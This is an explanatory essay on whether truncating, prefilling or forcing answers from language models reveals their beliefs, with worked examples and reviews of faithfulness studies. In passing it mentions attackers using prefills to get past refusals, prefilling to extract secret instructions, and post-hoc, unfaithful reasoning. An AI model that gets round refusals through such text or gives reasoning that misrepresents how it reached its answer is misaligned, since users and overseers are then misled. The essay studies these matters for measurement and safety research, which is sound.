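# Do truncation, prefilling and forced answers measure what a model believes?

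## How cutting, prefilling and forcing work

Researchers often stop a language model partway through its written reasoning, write part of its reply for it, or force it to answer immediately. They then treat the result as evidence of what the model believed at that moment. Conclusions about whether a model's reasoning drives its answers, and whether the model is safe, depend partly on this practice.

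Suppose a model is asked this multiple-choice question: "A shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then raises the new price by 10%. Does the coat now cost (A) $60, (B) $66, (C) $68 or (D) $72?" Without interruption, the model might write six sentences: "The coat starts at $80. A quarter of 80 is 20, so the sale price is $60. Then the price goes up by 10%. The 10% applies to $60, so it adds $6. That makes $66. The answer is B." Now suppose an experimenter stops the model after the second sentence and makes it answer immediately, and it still answers B.

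The letter alone does not show whether the model already believed B. It may have worked out the whole sum already, with the last four sentences only a write-up. Or it may have got no further than $60, and the demand for an answer set off a quick calculation that would not otherwise have happened at that point. It could also have made a lucky guess.

### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of this randomness, the same question can lead to different reasoning, and sometimes a different answer, on different runs.

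The earlier text in this loop doesn't have to come from the model. If an experimenter inserts a sentence, the model computes its next token from that sentence just as it would from one of its own. All the interventions below depend on this.

A conversation with a chatbot is also one long text. Markers divide it into turns and label each one with a role, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Programmers who use a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, send the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this format, and its competitors use it with small variations.

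Most current models write out their reasoning before they reply. This text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. It usually sits in a thinking block, a part of the assistant turn that comes before the reply and has its own opening and closing markers. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the model generates this block in the same way as the reply and draws on it for the final answer.

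### Six interventions on one question

The table applies each intervention to the coat question and separates the model's words from the experimenter's.

| Intervention | Model's words that stay | Experimenter's words | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The first two sentences of the trace | None | More reasoning, unless the experimenter also forces an answer |
| Closing the thinking block | The first two sentences | The marker that ends the block | A reply, perhaps with more working in it |
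| Adding an answer stem | The first two sentences | The closing marker, then "The best answer is (" | A letter |
| Prefilling the reply | The whole trace, or none if reasoning is off | "The coat costs $68, because" | The rest of the reply |
| Editing a step | The first sentence | "A quarter of 80 is 30, so the sale price is $50." | A new trace from that point, then a reply |
| Fabricating an earlier turn | None | A complete earlier reply choosing C, and a user message asking for a final answer | A new reply |

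Truncation means stopping a reasoning trace at a chosen point and discarding the rest. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used traces averaging four sentences and cut them after every sentence, starting from an empty trace. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) used much longer traces and mostly cut them at fixed fractions of their length, from 10% to 90%. Because these cut points depend on the trace's full length, the researchers let the model finish first, then replayed the opening part.

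A truncated trace gives no answer by itself. The experimenter has to insert something that makes the model commit, and what comes back is the forced answer. Wu and colleagues write the procedure in two stages. A model M takes a question q and produces a partial trace r, cut at point X. It then takes q, the partial trace and an inserted string i, and produces an answer a′:

M(q) → r₍:X₎, then M(q, r₍:X₎, i) → a′

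The experimenter therefore makes two choices, where to cut and what to insert, and either one could affect a′.

The inserted string can leave the model a lot of room to keep working on the problem or almost none. Wu and colleagues tested a string that only closes the thinking block, after which the model may still write some working in its reply. They compared it with one that also starts the required answer format, such as the box that conventionally holds the answer to a maths problem. They also tried a softer request, "Please answer faster", which leaves the thinking block open, so the model can continue until it ends the block itself.

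An answer stem is the opening of a sentence that only an answer can complete. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, the assistant turn after a question about the Greek name for the sun begins "The best answer is (" and the model supplies the letter. Lanham and colleagues added a new user turn asking for the single most likely answer, opened the assistant's reply with a similar stem, and read off the probability the model gave to each option as the next token. In this design, the model contributes its reasoning and one letter. The probabilities cover only the listed options, so a model that has not yet worked out the problem cannot indicate that.

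A prefill is text that someone else writes in the model's turn and the model then continues. Answer stems and edited steps fit this definition, but most people use the word to mean the start of the visible reply. Developers adopted the technique for practical reasons. Anthropic, for example, used to recommend it for skipping preambles and getting output in a fixed format. In research, the inserted words often push the model towards a particular answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. They then wrote roughly the first 25 words of a reply in favour of the option the model normally rejects, stopping mid-sentence for the model to continue.

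To edit a step, the experimenter changes part of the trace, deletes everything after the change and lets the model continue reasoning from there. Lanham and colleagues had a different language model write a mistaken version of one sentence. An experimenter can also replace the whole trace. In one condition, Wang and colleagues replaced it with reasoning for the opposite preference, cut off mid-sentence.

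Fabricating an earlier turn puts false text in the conversation history but leaves the model's current turn untouched. Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete reply it had never written, followed by a user message that acknowledged the reply and asked for a single final choice. The model could then use its whole new turn to agree with the false reply or abandon it.

These insertions differ in how likely the model would be to write them itself. Researchers describe this difference with terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. A language model's policy is its set of probabilities for the next token. Text is on-policy if the model would plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write it there. The first two sentences of the coat trace are on-policy, while "a quarter of 80 is 30" is off-policy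 for any model that can do the calculation.

The marker that closes the thinking block is also off-policy, though less obviously, because the model wrote every word before it. A model that has just written "the sale price is $60", with half the question still to do, would rarely stop reasoning there. Truncation followed by a forced answer therefore puts the model in a situation it would seldom have reached alone, even though truncation looks like the gentlest of the six interventions because it only removes text.

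### Resampling, probes and construct validity

Resampling means letting the model continue freely many times from one point and recording the spread of outcomes. From the second sentence of the coat trace, an experimenter might run a hundred continuations and find that 93 end in B and 7 in C. Because the experimenter adds no text, the spread shows how likely the model was to reach each answer without interference. It does not show whether the model had settled on B by that sentence or would work it out afterwards. The main practical drawback is the amount of computation, since every continuation is a full piece of reasoning.

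An activation probe avoids generating text altogether. On the way to each token the network computes long lists of numbers, its activations. Researchers collect these from many traces whose final answers they know, then train a small classifier to predict the final answer from the activations alone. If a probe reads B from the activations at the end of the second sentence, information pointing to B was present before anyone demanded an answer. (The model may or may not have been using that information.)

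Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A timed arithmetic test given to nervous children may measure nerves as much as arithmetic, and repeating it would give consistent scores without fixing the problem. Similarly, a model may answer B every time it is cut off at the same point, but do so because of the forcing.

### What researchers use the interventions for

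Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. If the forced answer after one sentence, and at every later cut, matches the answer after the full trace, then the later sentences probably didn't affect the answer. They call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was fixed. This inference depends heavily on the forced answer being the one the model had already reached at the cut.

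The method has to meet a much lower standard when the goal is to save computation. Long traces cost money and take time. Wu and colleagues' tests, for example, include programming problems from a benchmark on which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS takes more than six minutes per problem on average. Engineers have therefore tried budget forcing, which sets a hard limit on the length of the reasoning, and NoThinking, which uses a short prompt to skip the thinking block. For this purpose, a forced answer only has to be right often enough, whether or not the model held it beforehand.

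In an audit for hidden knowledge, the investigator suspects that a model knows or does something it won't disclose when asked. The investigator might begin the model's reply with "The instruction I was told to keep secret is" and see how the model continues. Construct validity matters here because the model can complete that sentence with a true secret or a plausible invention.

Safety evaluators use prefills to put a model in situations it might seldom reach on its own. In the misalignment-continuation tests that Wang and colleagues describe, the evaluator supplies a transcript in which the assistant has already begun to do something seriously harmful, then checks whether the model continues. Attackers also use prefills to get past a model's refusals. AI control, a family of methods for getting useful work from a model that its operators do not trust, also uses editing and resampling. A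 control system may replace a suspicious output, or sample a new one, before anything acts on it.

### Which models allow it

All six interventions are available with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs the model controls all the text it processes, including the markers. Wu and colleagues used open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They left proprietary models out of their main tests because the APIs did not support interrupting a model mid-reasoning.

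Proprietary models have become harder to test in this way. As of late 2026, Anthropic rejects prefilled replies on Claude 4.6 and all later models, and allows them on earlier Claude models only with thinking turned off. Developers never receive the raw reasoning trace. They get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the trace that they must send back unaltered. Developers also can't turn thinking off on several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't make the simplest comparison, with an answer given without any reasoning before it.

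Anthropic has since restricted edits to the surrounding conversation as well. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request fails if someone has changed the messages, tools or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that came before a thinking block. Developers can choose to have the API drop the block instead, and the model then answers without that reasoning. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts opened since August 31, 2026. Anthropic says it wants to prevent distillation, the unauthorised training of rival models on Claude's reasoning. Fabricated turns should still work if they are plain text and do not change anything before an existing thinking block, since *Preserved thinking* explains how to add a turn written by another company's model.

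OpenAI likewise hides the reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and passes it between requests only in encrypted form. A developer can cap the number of tokens, which truncates the reasoning if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning. The developer then gets an incomplete response that may contain no answer, and has no way to force one from the text so far.

Google's Gemini models return encrypted "thought signatures", which Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to send back unchanged. If a developer edits an earlier turn, Google removes the reasoning that no longer matches from the model's context. The request still goes through, so an experimenter who didn't know this could believe the model was continuing from reasoning that had been removed. Gemini will probably stop supporting prefill too. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026)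 list the role of the last turn in a request among the possible breaking changes for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Outside researchers have improvised ways to prefill models. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. When a proprietary model did not accept text in its real thinking block, they opened an imitation block in the visible reply. Wu and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.4-Mini. Both workarounds test how a model treats reasoning-like text in its answer, and it may treat its actual reasoning differently. The companies can still run the full set of interventions on their own models, but most of the evidence that outsiders can check comes from open-weight models and older proprietary ones such as Claude Opus 4.5.

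## What a forced answer could be a measure of

A claim that a model "believed" B partway through its reasoning could mean that B was its final answer, the one it would have reached without interference. It could mean that B was its working answer, the one best supported by its computation so far, even if further work would have changed it. Or it could mean that B was a standing belief, a stable state that guides the model's behaviour across contexts and so also shows up when someone rephrases the question or asks for a decision that depends on the answer.

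In people too, a current leaning, an eventual choice and a long-held belief can differ. Ten seconds into a move, a chess player may be leaning towards moving the knight but settle on the bishop after another minute's thought. The same player may have believed for years that bishops are worth slightly more than knights.

Researchers need to measure different things for different purposes. Lanham and colleagues' test for post-hoc reasoning depends on the working answer. Someone who wants to predict what a model is about to do needs its destination. An auditor looking for hidden knowledge needs a standing belief, since a secret that appears under only one prompt may be made up.

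### Two distributions at the same point

Take a question and the first k steps of a model's reasoning trace, where a step can be a sentence, a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens. The natural answer distribution gives the chance of each final answer if the model continues freely from there:

Nₖ(a) = P(final answer is a | question, first k steps)

This averages over every way the trace might go on, weighting each continuation by how likely the model is to write it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity and follows it from the start of a trace to the end. There are too many possible continuations to calculate it exactly, so researchers estimate it by resampling. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 continuations from each point, which gives a margin of error of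 eight or nine percentage points either way if the true value is 60%.

The forced-answer distribution adds the experimenter's text to the condition:

Fₖ(a) = P(answer is a | question, first k steps, inserted text)

For a multiple-choice question, measuring Fₖ takes much less compute than measuring Nₖ, because one run of the network gives the probability of every letter. But a given prefix has only one Nₖ for fixed sampling settings, while its Fₖ also depends on the inserted text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) closed the thinking block of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, opened a data field named "answer" and took the next token. The paper used this wording because it most often made the model give one of the four letters immediately. This is a sensible way to collect data, but it selects the wording for compliance.

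The measured accuracy of a model's answer at a given point in its reasoning can depend a good deal on the choice of ending. *VERS* (2026) opened an answer box after every paragraph to get the model's current answer, and stopped once the model had given the same answer four times in a row. On 387 questions, that answer was right 39.5% of the time. When *VERS* instead closed the thinking block at the same point and let the model write out an answer, the answer was right 49.4% of the time. Writing out an answer leaves room for more working, which probably explains part of the gap.

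### When the two disagree

In the earlier coat question, a weaker model might begin with these three sentences: "The coat starts at $80. A quarter of 80 is 20, so the sale price is $60. Then the price goes up by 10%." The right next step is to add 10% of $60, which gives $66, answer B. The tempting mistake is to add 10% of the original $80, which gives $68, answer C.

The experimenter resamples from this point, and 60% of continuations end in B and 40% in C. The experimenter then goes back to the same point, closes the thinking block and adds "The best answer is (". The model now assigns a probability of 10% to B and 90% to C.

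If belief means the answer the model would eventually reach, the forced answer is wrong, because it picks the less likely outcome and overstates its probability by 50 percentage points. "Belief" is also a slightly odd word for a 60–40 split, because the model has not settled on an answer and which way the next sentence goes depends on chance.

If belief means the working answer, C could be what the model believed. The model had $80, $60 and 10% to work with, and $68 may have been the combination it reached most readily at that moment. The 60% for B wouldn't count against this, because most of the runs that end in B may depend on a sentence the model had not yet written ("The 10% applies to $60"). But the same 90% would appear if the model had computed nothing about the final price and the stem prompted a quick guess. Fₖ alone can't distinguish these cases, so we also need evidence from before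 the insertion, such as an activation probe.

If belief means a standing belief, neither number is enough to measure it. The experimenter would also have to ask, from the same point, whether, say, $67 would buy the coat. A model that believes C should answer no, and one that believes B should answer yes. If C turns up only after this stem, the model tends to complete the stem with C but has no standing belief about the price.

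A forced answer can be a poor predictor of the answer a model would reach if it continued. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested a small open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on maths problems. They took 90 points in its reasoning where a forced answer was correct and inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to find an earlier error and name a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and matched the planted wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When they let the model continue instead, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence.

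The planted sentence makes this an extreme case. When no sentence was planted, Zhou and colleagues ran four new continuations from each of 379 points where the forced answer was correct, and 96.4% of the continuations were also correct. Because they chose only points where the forced answer was correct, this figure doesn't show how often the model would reach the correct answer from points where the forced answer was wrong.

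In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced answers from a forecasting model before it had reasoned. These answers mostly matched its eventual forecasts, and the researchers concluded that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". The match makes an early forced answer a good predictor of the final forecast, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast was already there or whether the model produces the same forecast whenever anything makes it commit.

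### Why forced accuracy would be flat if it measured the destination

A simple property of averages gives a way to check whether Fₖ and Nₖ are the same thing, without resampling from a single prefix.

After three sentences of the coat trace, the chance of ending in B is 60%. Suppose the fourth sentence can go two ways. With probability 60% the model writes that the 10% applies to $60, and from there it ends in B 98% of the time. With probability 40% it writes that 10% of $80 is $8, and from there it ends in B only 3% of the time. The average after the fourth sentence is

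0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 3% = 58.8% + 1.2% = 60%

Each individual trace has moved a long way and the average has not moved at all. It can't, because the original 60% already counted both branches in proportion to how often the model takes them. In general:

E[Nₖ₊₁(a) | question, first k steps] = Nₖ(a)

Applying this repeatedly from the start of the trace gives, for any k fixed in advance,

E[Nₖ(correct)] = N₀(correct) = accuracy of the uncut traces

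Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of ending with a correct answer is a martingale under any fixed way of continuing the trace, whether further reasoning helps the model or hurts it.

If Fₖ equalled Nₖ on every prefix, forced-answer accuracy would equal the uncut accuracy at every k. So if forced-answer accuracy rises with k, Fₖ and Nₖ differ on at least some prefixes. The gap between forced and uncut accuracy at a given k is a lower limit on how much they differ on average. For example, if forced answers are right 45% of the time after three sentences, and the same model is right 80% of the time when it isn't cut off, the probabilities that Fₖ and Nₖ give to the correct answer differ by at least 35 percentage points on average at that cut.

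This test can show that the two differ, but a flat line would not prove them equal, because Fₖ could be too high on half the questions and too low on the rest.

The average also has to include all of the model's own traces. A trace that finishes before step k has to stay in the average with its final answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four traces, three of them correct. If two of the correct ones finish early and are dropped, accuracy falls from 75% to 50% even though no answer has changed. Keeping only the traces that end correctly has the opposite effect. Bachmann and colleagues, who call Nₖ(correct) the "potential", prove that its average over such traces can't fall as k grows, and it will normally rise. A rising curve from successful traces alone is therefore no evidence that Fₖ differs from Nₖ.

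Cutting at a fraction of the trace, as Wu and colleagues mostly did, causes a subtler problem. The averages stay equal if the rule for where to cut uses only the text so far, but the 10% point depends on the trace's final length. In an extreme case, a model's traces might all begin identically, with half taking 10 steps and ending right and half taking 100 steps and ending wrong, so uncut accuracy is 50%. Cutting at 10% stops the short traces after step 1, when the chance of ending correct is still 50%. It stops the long ones after step 10, when that chance is zero because any correct trace would have finished. The average of Nₖ at the 10% cut is therefore 25%, and it climbs to 50% by the end of the trace with no forcing involved. Real traces won't divide so neatly, but with fractional cuts the equality is still only approximate, so a small rise shows little.

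If the curve rises a lot, Fₖ can't be measuring the destination. It could still be measuring the working answer, since a model that is further through a sum should have a better working answer. However, the curve would also rise if the model were only guessing at every cut, because a longer trace gives it more to guess from.

The average also stays flat whether or not the model reasons well. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the martingale property as a standard of rationality, meaning that a rational reasoner's current opinion should not predict which way that opinion will move next. They had a second model score how confident various models sounded before and after reasoning, and found that the models tended to move further towards their initial leaning. Nₖ can't drift predictably like this, because it is defined as the actual chance that the model will end up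 at a given answer.

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity decades ago, when they asked whether people who have to respond before they finish thinking show partial information or just guess. Meyer, Irwin and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, mixed ordinary trials with trials in which a signal demanded an immediate response. They assumed that normal thinking and a separate guessing process race independently to produce the response, which let them subtract the responses that normal thinking had finished in time and estimate how accurate the guesses were. The results depended on the task. As Meyer reports in *Modern mental chronometry*, guesses about whether a single string such as MAID or BROP was a word improved steadily to nearly 85% correct, which suggests that information built up gradually. Guesses about whether two strings were of the same kind stayed near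 chance for a while and then levelled off at about 68%. Kounios, in *Speed-accuracy decomposition yields a sudden insight into all-or-none information processing*, found little or no partial information when people solved anagrams. A review, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, questions whether a response that has to wait for an outside signal has much to do with normal choice, and mostly prefers the mixed design for that reason. Meyer also warns that if people go from knowing nothing to knowing the answer in one step, but at a different moment on each trial, the averaged curve still rises smoothly. A forced-answer curve averaged over many traces could hide sudden jumps in the same way.

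### Same text, same internal state

Language models have one great advantage over people here, which is that an experimenter can put a model back exactly where it was.

The activations at each token depend only on the network's fixed parameters and the text up to that token. So if the experimenter feeds the first three sentences of the coat trace back in, after the same question and instructions, the activations are the same as when the model first wrote those sentences, apart from tiny rounding differences. Adding text after the cut doesn't change these activations, so everything the model had computed by then is still present when it gives the forced answer.

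The answer, however, comes from new computation. The model processes the inserted tokens through every layer, drawing on the earlier activations, and can compute more from them. In the worked example, the model could have calculated "$68" from "10%" and "$80" before the cut or while processing "The best answer is (".

Truncation with a forced answer therefore keeps an on-policy prefix and adds an off-policy ending, so the doubt is only about the ending. Prefilling a reply after a complete trace is similar because the model wrote the reasoning itself and the inserted text starts with the reply.

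Editing a step makes the prefix off-policy. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on words it would have been unlikely to choose, and its activations from the edit onwards are ones it might never have had. A fabricated earlier turn has the same effect before the model's current reasoning begins. Resampling adds no foreign text, but it can't remove any either. Resampling from an edited prefix therefore gives a good estimate of how the model would continue from that prefix, but the model would rarely have produced the prefix itself.

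The two kinds of departure can also combine. Zhou and colleagues chose 90 points where forcing an answer without the planted sentence always gave the right answer. Planting the sentence without forcing an answer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Doing both made two thirds of the answers wrong. Testing each intervention separately would not have revealed this effect.

Zhou and colleagues have some evidence on how unnatural it is for a model to answer at an arbitrary cut. They tried 160 truncated chains without their forcing text, and in 69% of cases the model gave no answer. In the rest, the unforced and forced answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. That is fairly reassuring about the wording of the forcing text, but only for the minority of cuts where the model was ready to answer anyway, since the others had no unforced answer to compare with.

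### What would count as a belief

To test for a standing belief, we need an account of what one would be. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They apply these to representations inside the network because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. An experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. A model can't collect the money, and it's unclear whether it would want to, so a forced answer comes without that incentive.

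Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and false beliefs would not explain that. But accuracy isn't enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect true statements. The probes scored over 80% on common facts, but between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

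Coherence means that the beliefs fit together and stay the same when the question is rephrased. A model that believes the coat costs $66 should also reject $68, and should accept that the coat costs more than it did in the sale. Uniformity means that the same representation, read in the same way, captures beliefs about every subject, from sums to cities. Herrmann and Levinstein concede some weak evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

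Use means that the model draws on the representation to decide what to write. An experimenter can test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes to match. In the coat example, the experimenter would find whatever represents "$68" at the cut and change it to "$66". If the forced answer changed but the free continuations did not, the representation would affect the response to the stem and little else.

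All four come in degrees. The best argument for them is that someone could use a state that meets them to predict a model's behaviour on questions whose answers nobody knows, and to catch the model saying something it internally marks as false. But they may be too strict for what forced answers are supposed to reveal. The working answer to a half-finished sum is temporary. It should change, even one sentence later, if the next step goes differently, and it doesn't matter much whether the network stores it in the same way as facts about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs should be over time, though they think it may be reasonable to require some consistency within a single conversation. For working answers, use seems the most important of the four, because a result that doesn't affect what the model writes next is hardly part of its working.

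Some sceptics deny that language models have beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. This argument has some force for forced answers, since a letter is by far the most likely next token after "The best answer is (", and producing one is therefore no sign of conviction. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they still came to track the truth about some things because it helped. Similarly, a model predicting the last line of a worked sum will do better if it gets the sum right.

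A less sweeping view is that a model has only dispositions, each tied to a context. It tends to write C after one stem and to reach B if left alone, and it might do something else if asked whether $67 is enough. This view fits the evidence on forced answers fairly well. Zhou and colleagues' model gave the planted answer when it had to answer immediately and the correct one when it could continue, and those results don't require a single belief behind both answers. The worked example is also no longer puzzling on this view, because Nₖ and Fₖ correctly describe different dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for something similar, suggesting that a model might track the truth piecemeal, which would give it beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

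This view is weak because a list of dispositions gives no basis for predicting what a model will do in a context nobody has tried, and safety evaluators worry most about those contexts. Dispositions can also have a common cause. If altering one internal representation changed the forced answer, the free continuations and the reply about the $67 together, a single state would explain this much better than three separate tendencies that happened to change at once.

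## Experiments that cut reasoning short and ask for the answer

### The early-answering test

The standard truncation experiment, called early answering, dates from 2023, when Lanham and colleagues ran it on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as a chat assistant. They collected 100 reasoning traces for each question in eight multiple-choice question sets. They forced an answer at every sentence break, starting from an empty trace, and measured how often the answer at each cut matched the answer after the full trace.

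Plotting these matches against the share of the trace the model could see gives a curve that ends at 100%. If the curve starts close to 100%, the written reasoning made almost no difference to the answer.

To reduce a curve to one number, Lanham and colleagues measured the area above it. Suppose the forced answer matches the final one 40% of the time with no reasoning, then 50%, 60% and 90% as the model gets back one, two and three sentences of a four-sentence trace. The average height of the curve is 67.5%, so the area above it is 0.325. A score of 0 would mean that no cut ever changed an answer. The scores for the eight question sets varied a great deal:

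| Question set | Area above the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
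| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the three science sets, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and agreement with the final answer stayed low until the last two sentences of reasoning. The scores had little relation to whether reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score although reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so the model must have changed about as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones.

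When cutting the reasoning short did not change the answer, Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that the reasoning after the cut was post-hoc. They did not call it proof, because they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" also compares models of different sizes, using a version of the test that takes less compute because it compares only the answer given without reasoning and the answer given after the full trace. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size tested. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often as models got bigger and as the sums got easier. The paper concludes that anyone who needs reasoning that accurately represents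 how the model reached its answer, known as faithful reasoning, might have to choose a less capable model.

### Why an answer can survive the cut

The simplest reason for a model to give the same answer with and without reasoning is that the question was easy. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time either way. Each question has one right answer, so the two answers can differ only when at least one is wrong, which happens at most 4% + 4% = 8% of the time. The same calculation gives a maximum of 22% for ARC Challenge, 34% for OpenBookQA and 61% for MMLU, but sets no limit for AQuA and LogiQA. Ranking the question sets by this maximum gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Lanham and colleagues' score.

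So the score partly depends on how well the model could already answer the questions. The model could answer ARC Easy without writing any reasoning, but a model that always took its final answer from the trace would have scored almost as low, provided its traces were as accurate as the answers it gave without reasoning.

A model can also give the same answer with and without reasoning because it tends to choose a particular letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the with-and-without comparison on three families of open models. The smallest, a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, gave the same answer both ways about 99% of the time on most of the question sets. By Lanham and colleagues' logic, its reasoning was almost entirely post-hoc, but it was choosing the same letter over and over, and its accuracy was no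 better than chance. In the standard TruthfulQA file the right answer is always A, and this model scored 100% on a sample of it without reasoning. After the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

Their correction divides one rate by another:

normalised score = (share of answers that reasoning leaves unchanged) ÷ (share of letters that shuffling the options leaves unchanged)

A model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that chooses among four options by their content should repeat its letter only about a quarter of the time after a shuffle, because the right answer has usually moved, so its score can approach 4. With this correction, the apparently extreme post-hoc reasoning of the small Pythia models largely disappeared.

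The corrected score followed accuracy closely. A linear fit on accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the score across models and question sets, up from 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues argue that this makes the measure a poor guide to faithfulness, since it would imply that a model becomes less faithful whenever it gets better at a task.

Some of that 74% comes from the correction itself, because a more accurate model follows the content of the options and so has a smaller denominator. But the researchers also ran a version without the division, giving the model the options in one order with reasoning and in another order without it. Accuracy then accounted for 86% of the variation. On ARC Challenge, for example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was right about 77% of the time and kept its answer 75% of the time. The smallest Pythia model was right about 25% of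 the time and kept its answer 23% of the time.

Bentham and colleagues tested only the cut that removes the whole trace, and couldn't get access to the proprietary models in the original study. Their results still weaken the conclusion about model size. The 13-billion-parameter optimum did not carry over. In the Pythia family the turning point came at about 1 billion parameters, and Llama 2 models changed their answers less as they grew from 7 billion upwards. Bentham and colleagues also suggest that a larger model may hold the content of the reasoning steps in its parameters and use it without writing it out. The model would then really have an early answer, but the test can't distinguish this from an easy question because the two largely coincide.

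### Answers that settle before the end

Reasoning models now write hundreds of sentences, so researchers can measure when the forced answer stops changing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, closed the thinking block after every sentence and had the model give its most probable answer. They found the earliest sentence from which the forced answer stayed the same until the end. If that is the seventh sentence of ten, the answer convergence ratio is 0.7.

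In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many records Harald sold, given that Marilyn sold ten times as many and the two sold 88,000 together. The forced answer was 1,000 at first, then 8,800, then 8,000, and it stayed at 8,000 while the model double-checked its division.

Their main finding is that models typically converge on an answer to maths problems after 60% of the steps. The distributions for their main example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, suggest that most traces converge later. The most common convergence point was about 80% of the way through the steps on GSM8K (school maths) and MATH-500 (competition maths), and about 90% on GPQA Diamond (graduate science) and AIME 2024 (harder competition maths). Both findings can be true if a minority of traces converge very early and lower the average. On factual questions from Natural Questions, the most common convergence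 point was near the start.

The ratio can't be calculated until the trace is finished. As a substitute, Liu and Wang tried stopping the model once it had given the same forced answer after ten sentences in a row. This cut the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91% to 55% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME. So on at least 36% of MATH-500 problems, the model had settled on a wrong forced answer but would probably have reached the right one if allowed to continue.

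This counts against treating a stable forced answer as a belief. A model can repeat the same guess after each of ten sentences because those sentences only set up the problem and give it nothing better to go on. In *VERS*, four matching answers were also a weak sign that the answer was right. Liu and Wang got much better results by training a small network on the model's activations to recognise when the answer had settled. This kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 90% and saved 17% of the tokens.

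When the answer really has settled, the model has often already written it down. In another of their examples, the model calculates that a lemon tree pays for itself after 12 years and then writes, "Wait, let me double-check my calculations". If forced to answer at that point, it only has to copy the 12. Liu and Wang read the GPQA answers that the 32-billion-parameter model had originally got right and that their trained network had cut short. In 63.6% of cases, the model had reached the right answer and carried on unnecessarily, and in 18.2% it stopped as soon as it got there. The model gave the right answer without reasoning that supported it in only 3% of cases. The sample was small, probably about 33 answers, but it suggests that late forced answers mostly repeat what the model has already written.

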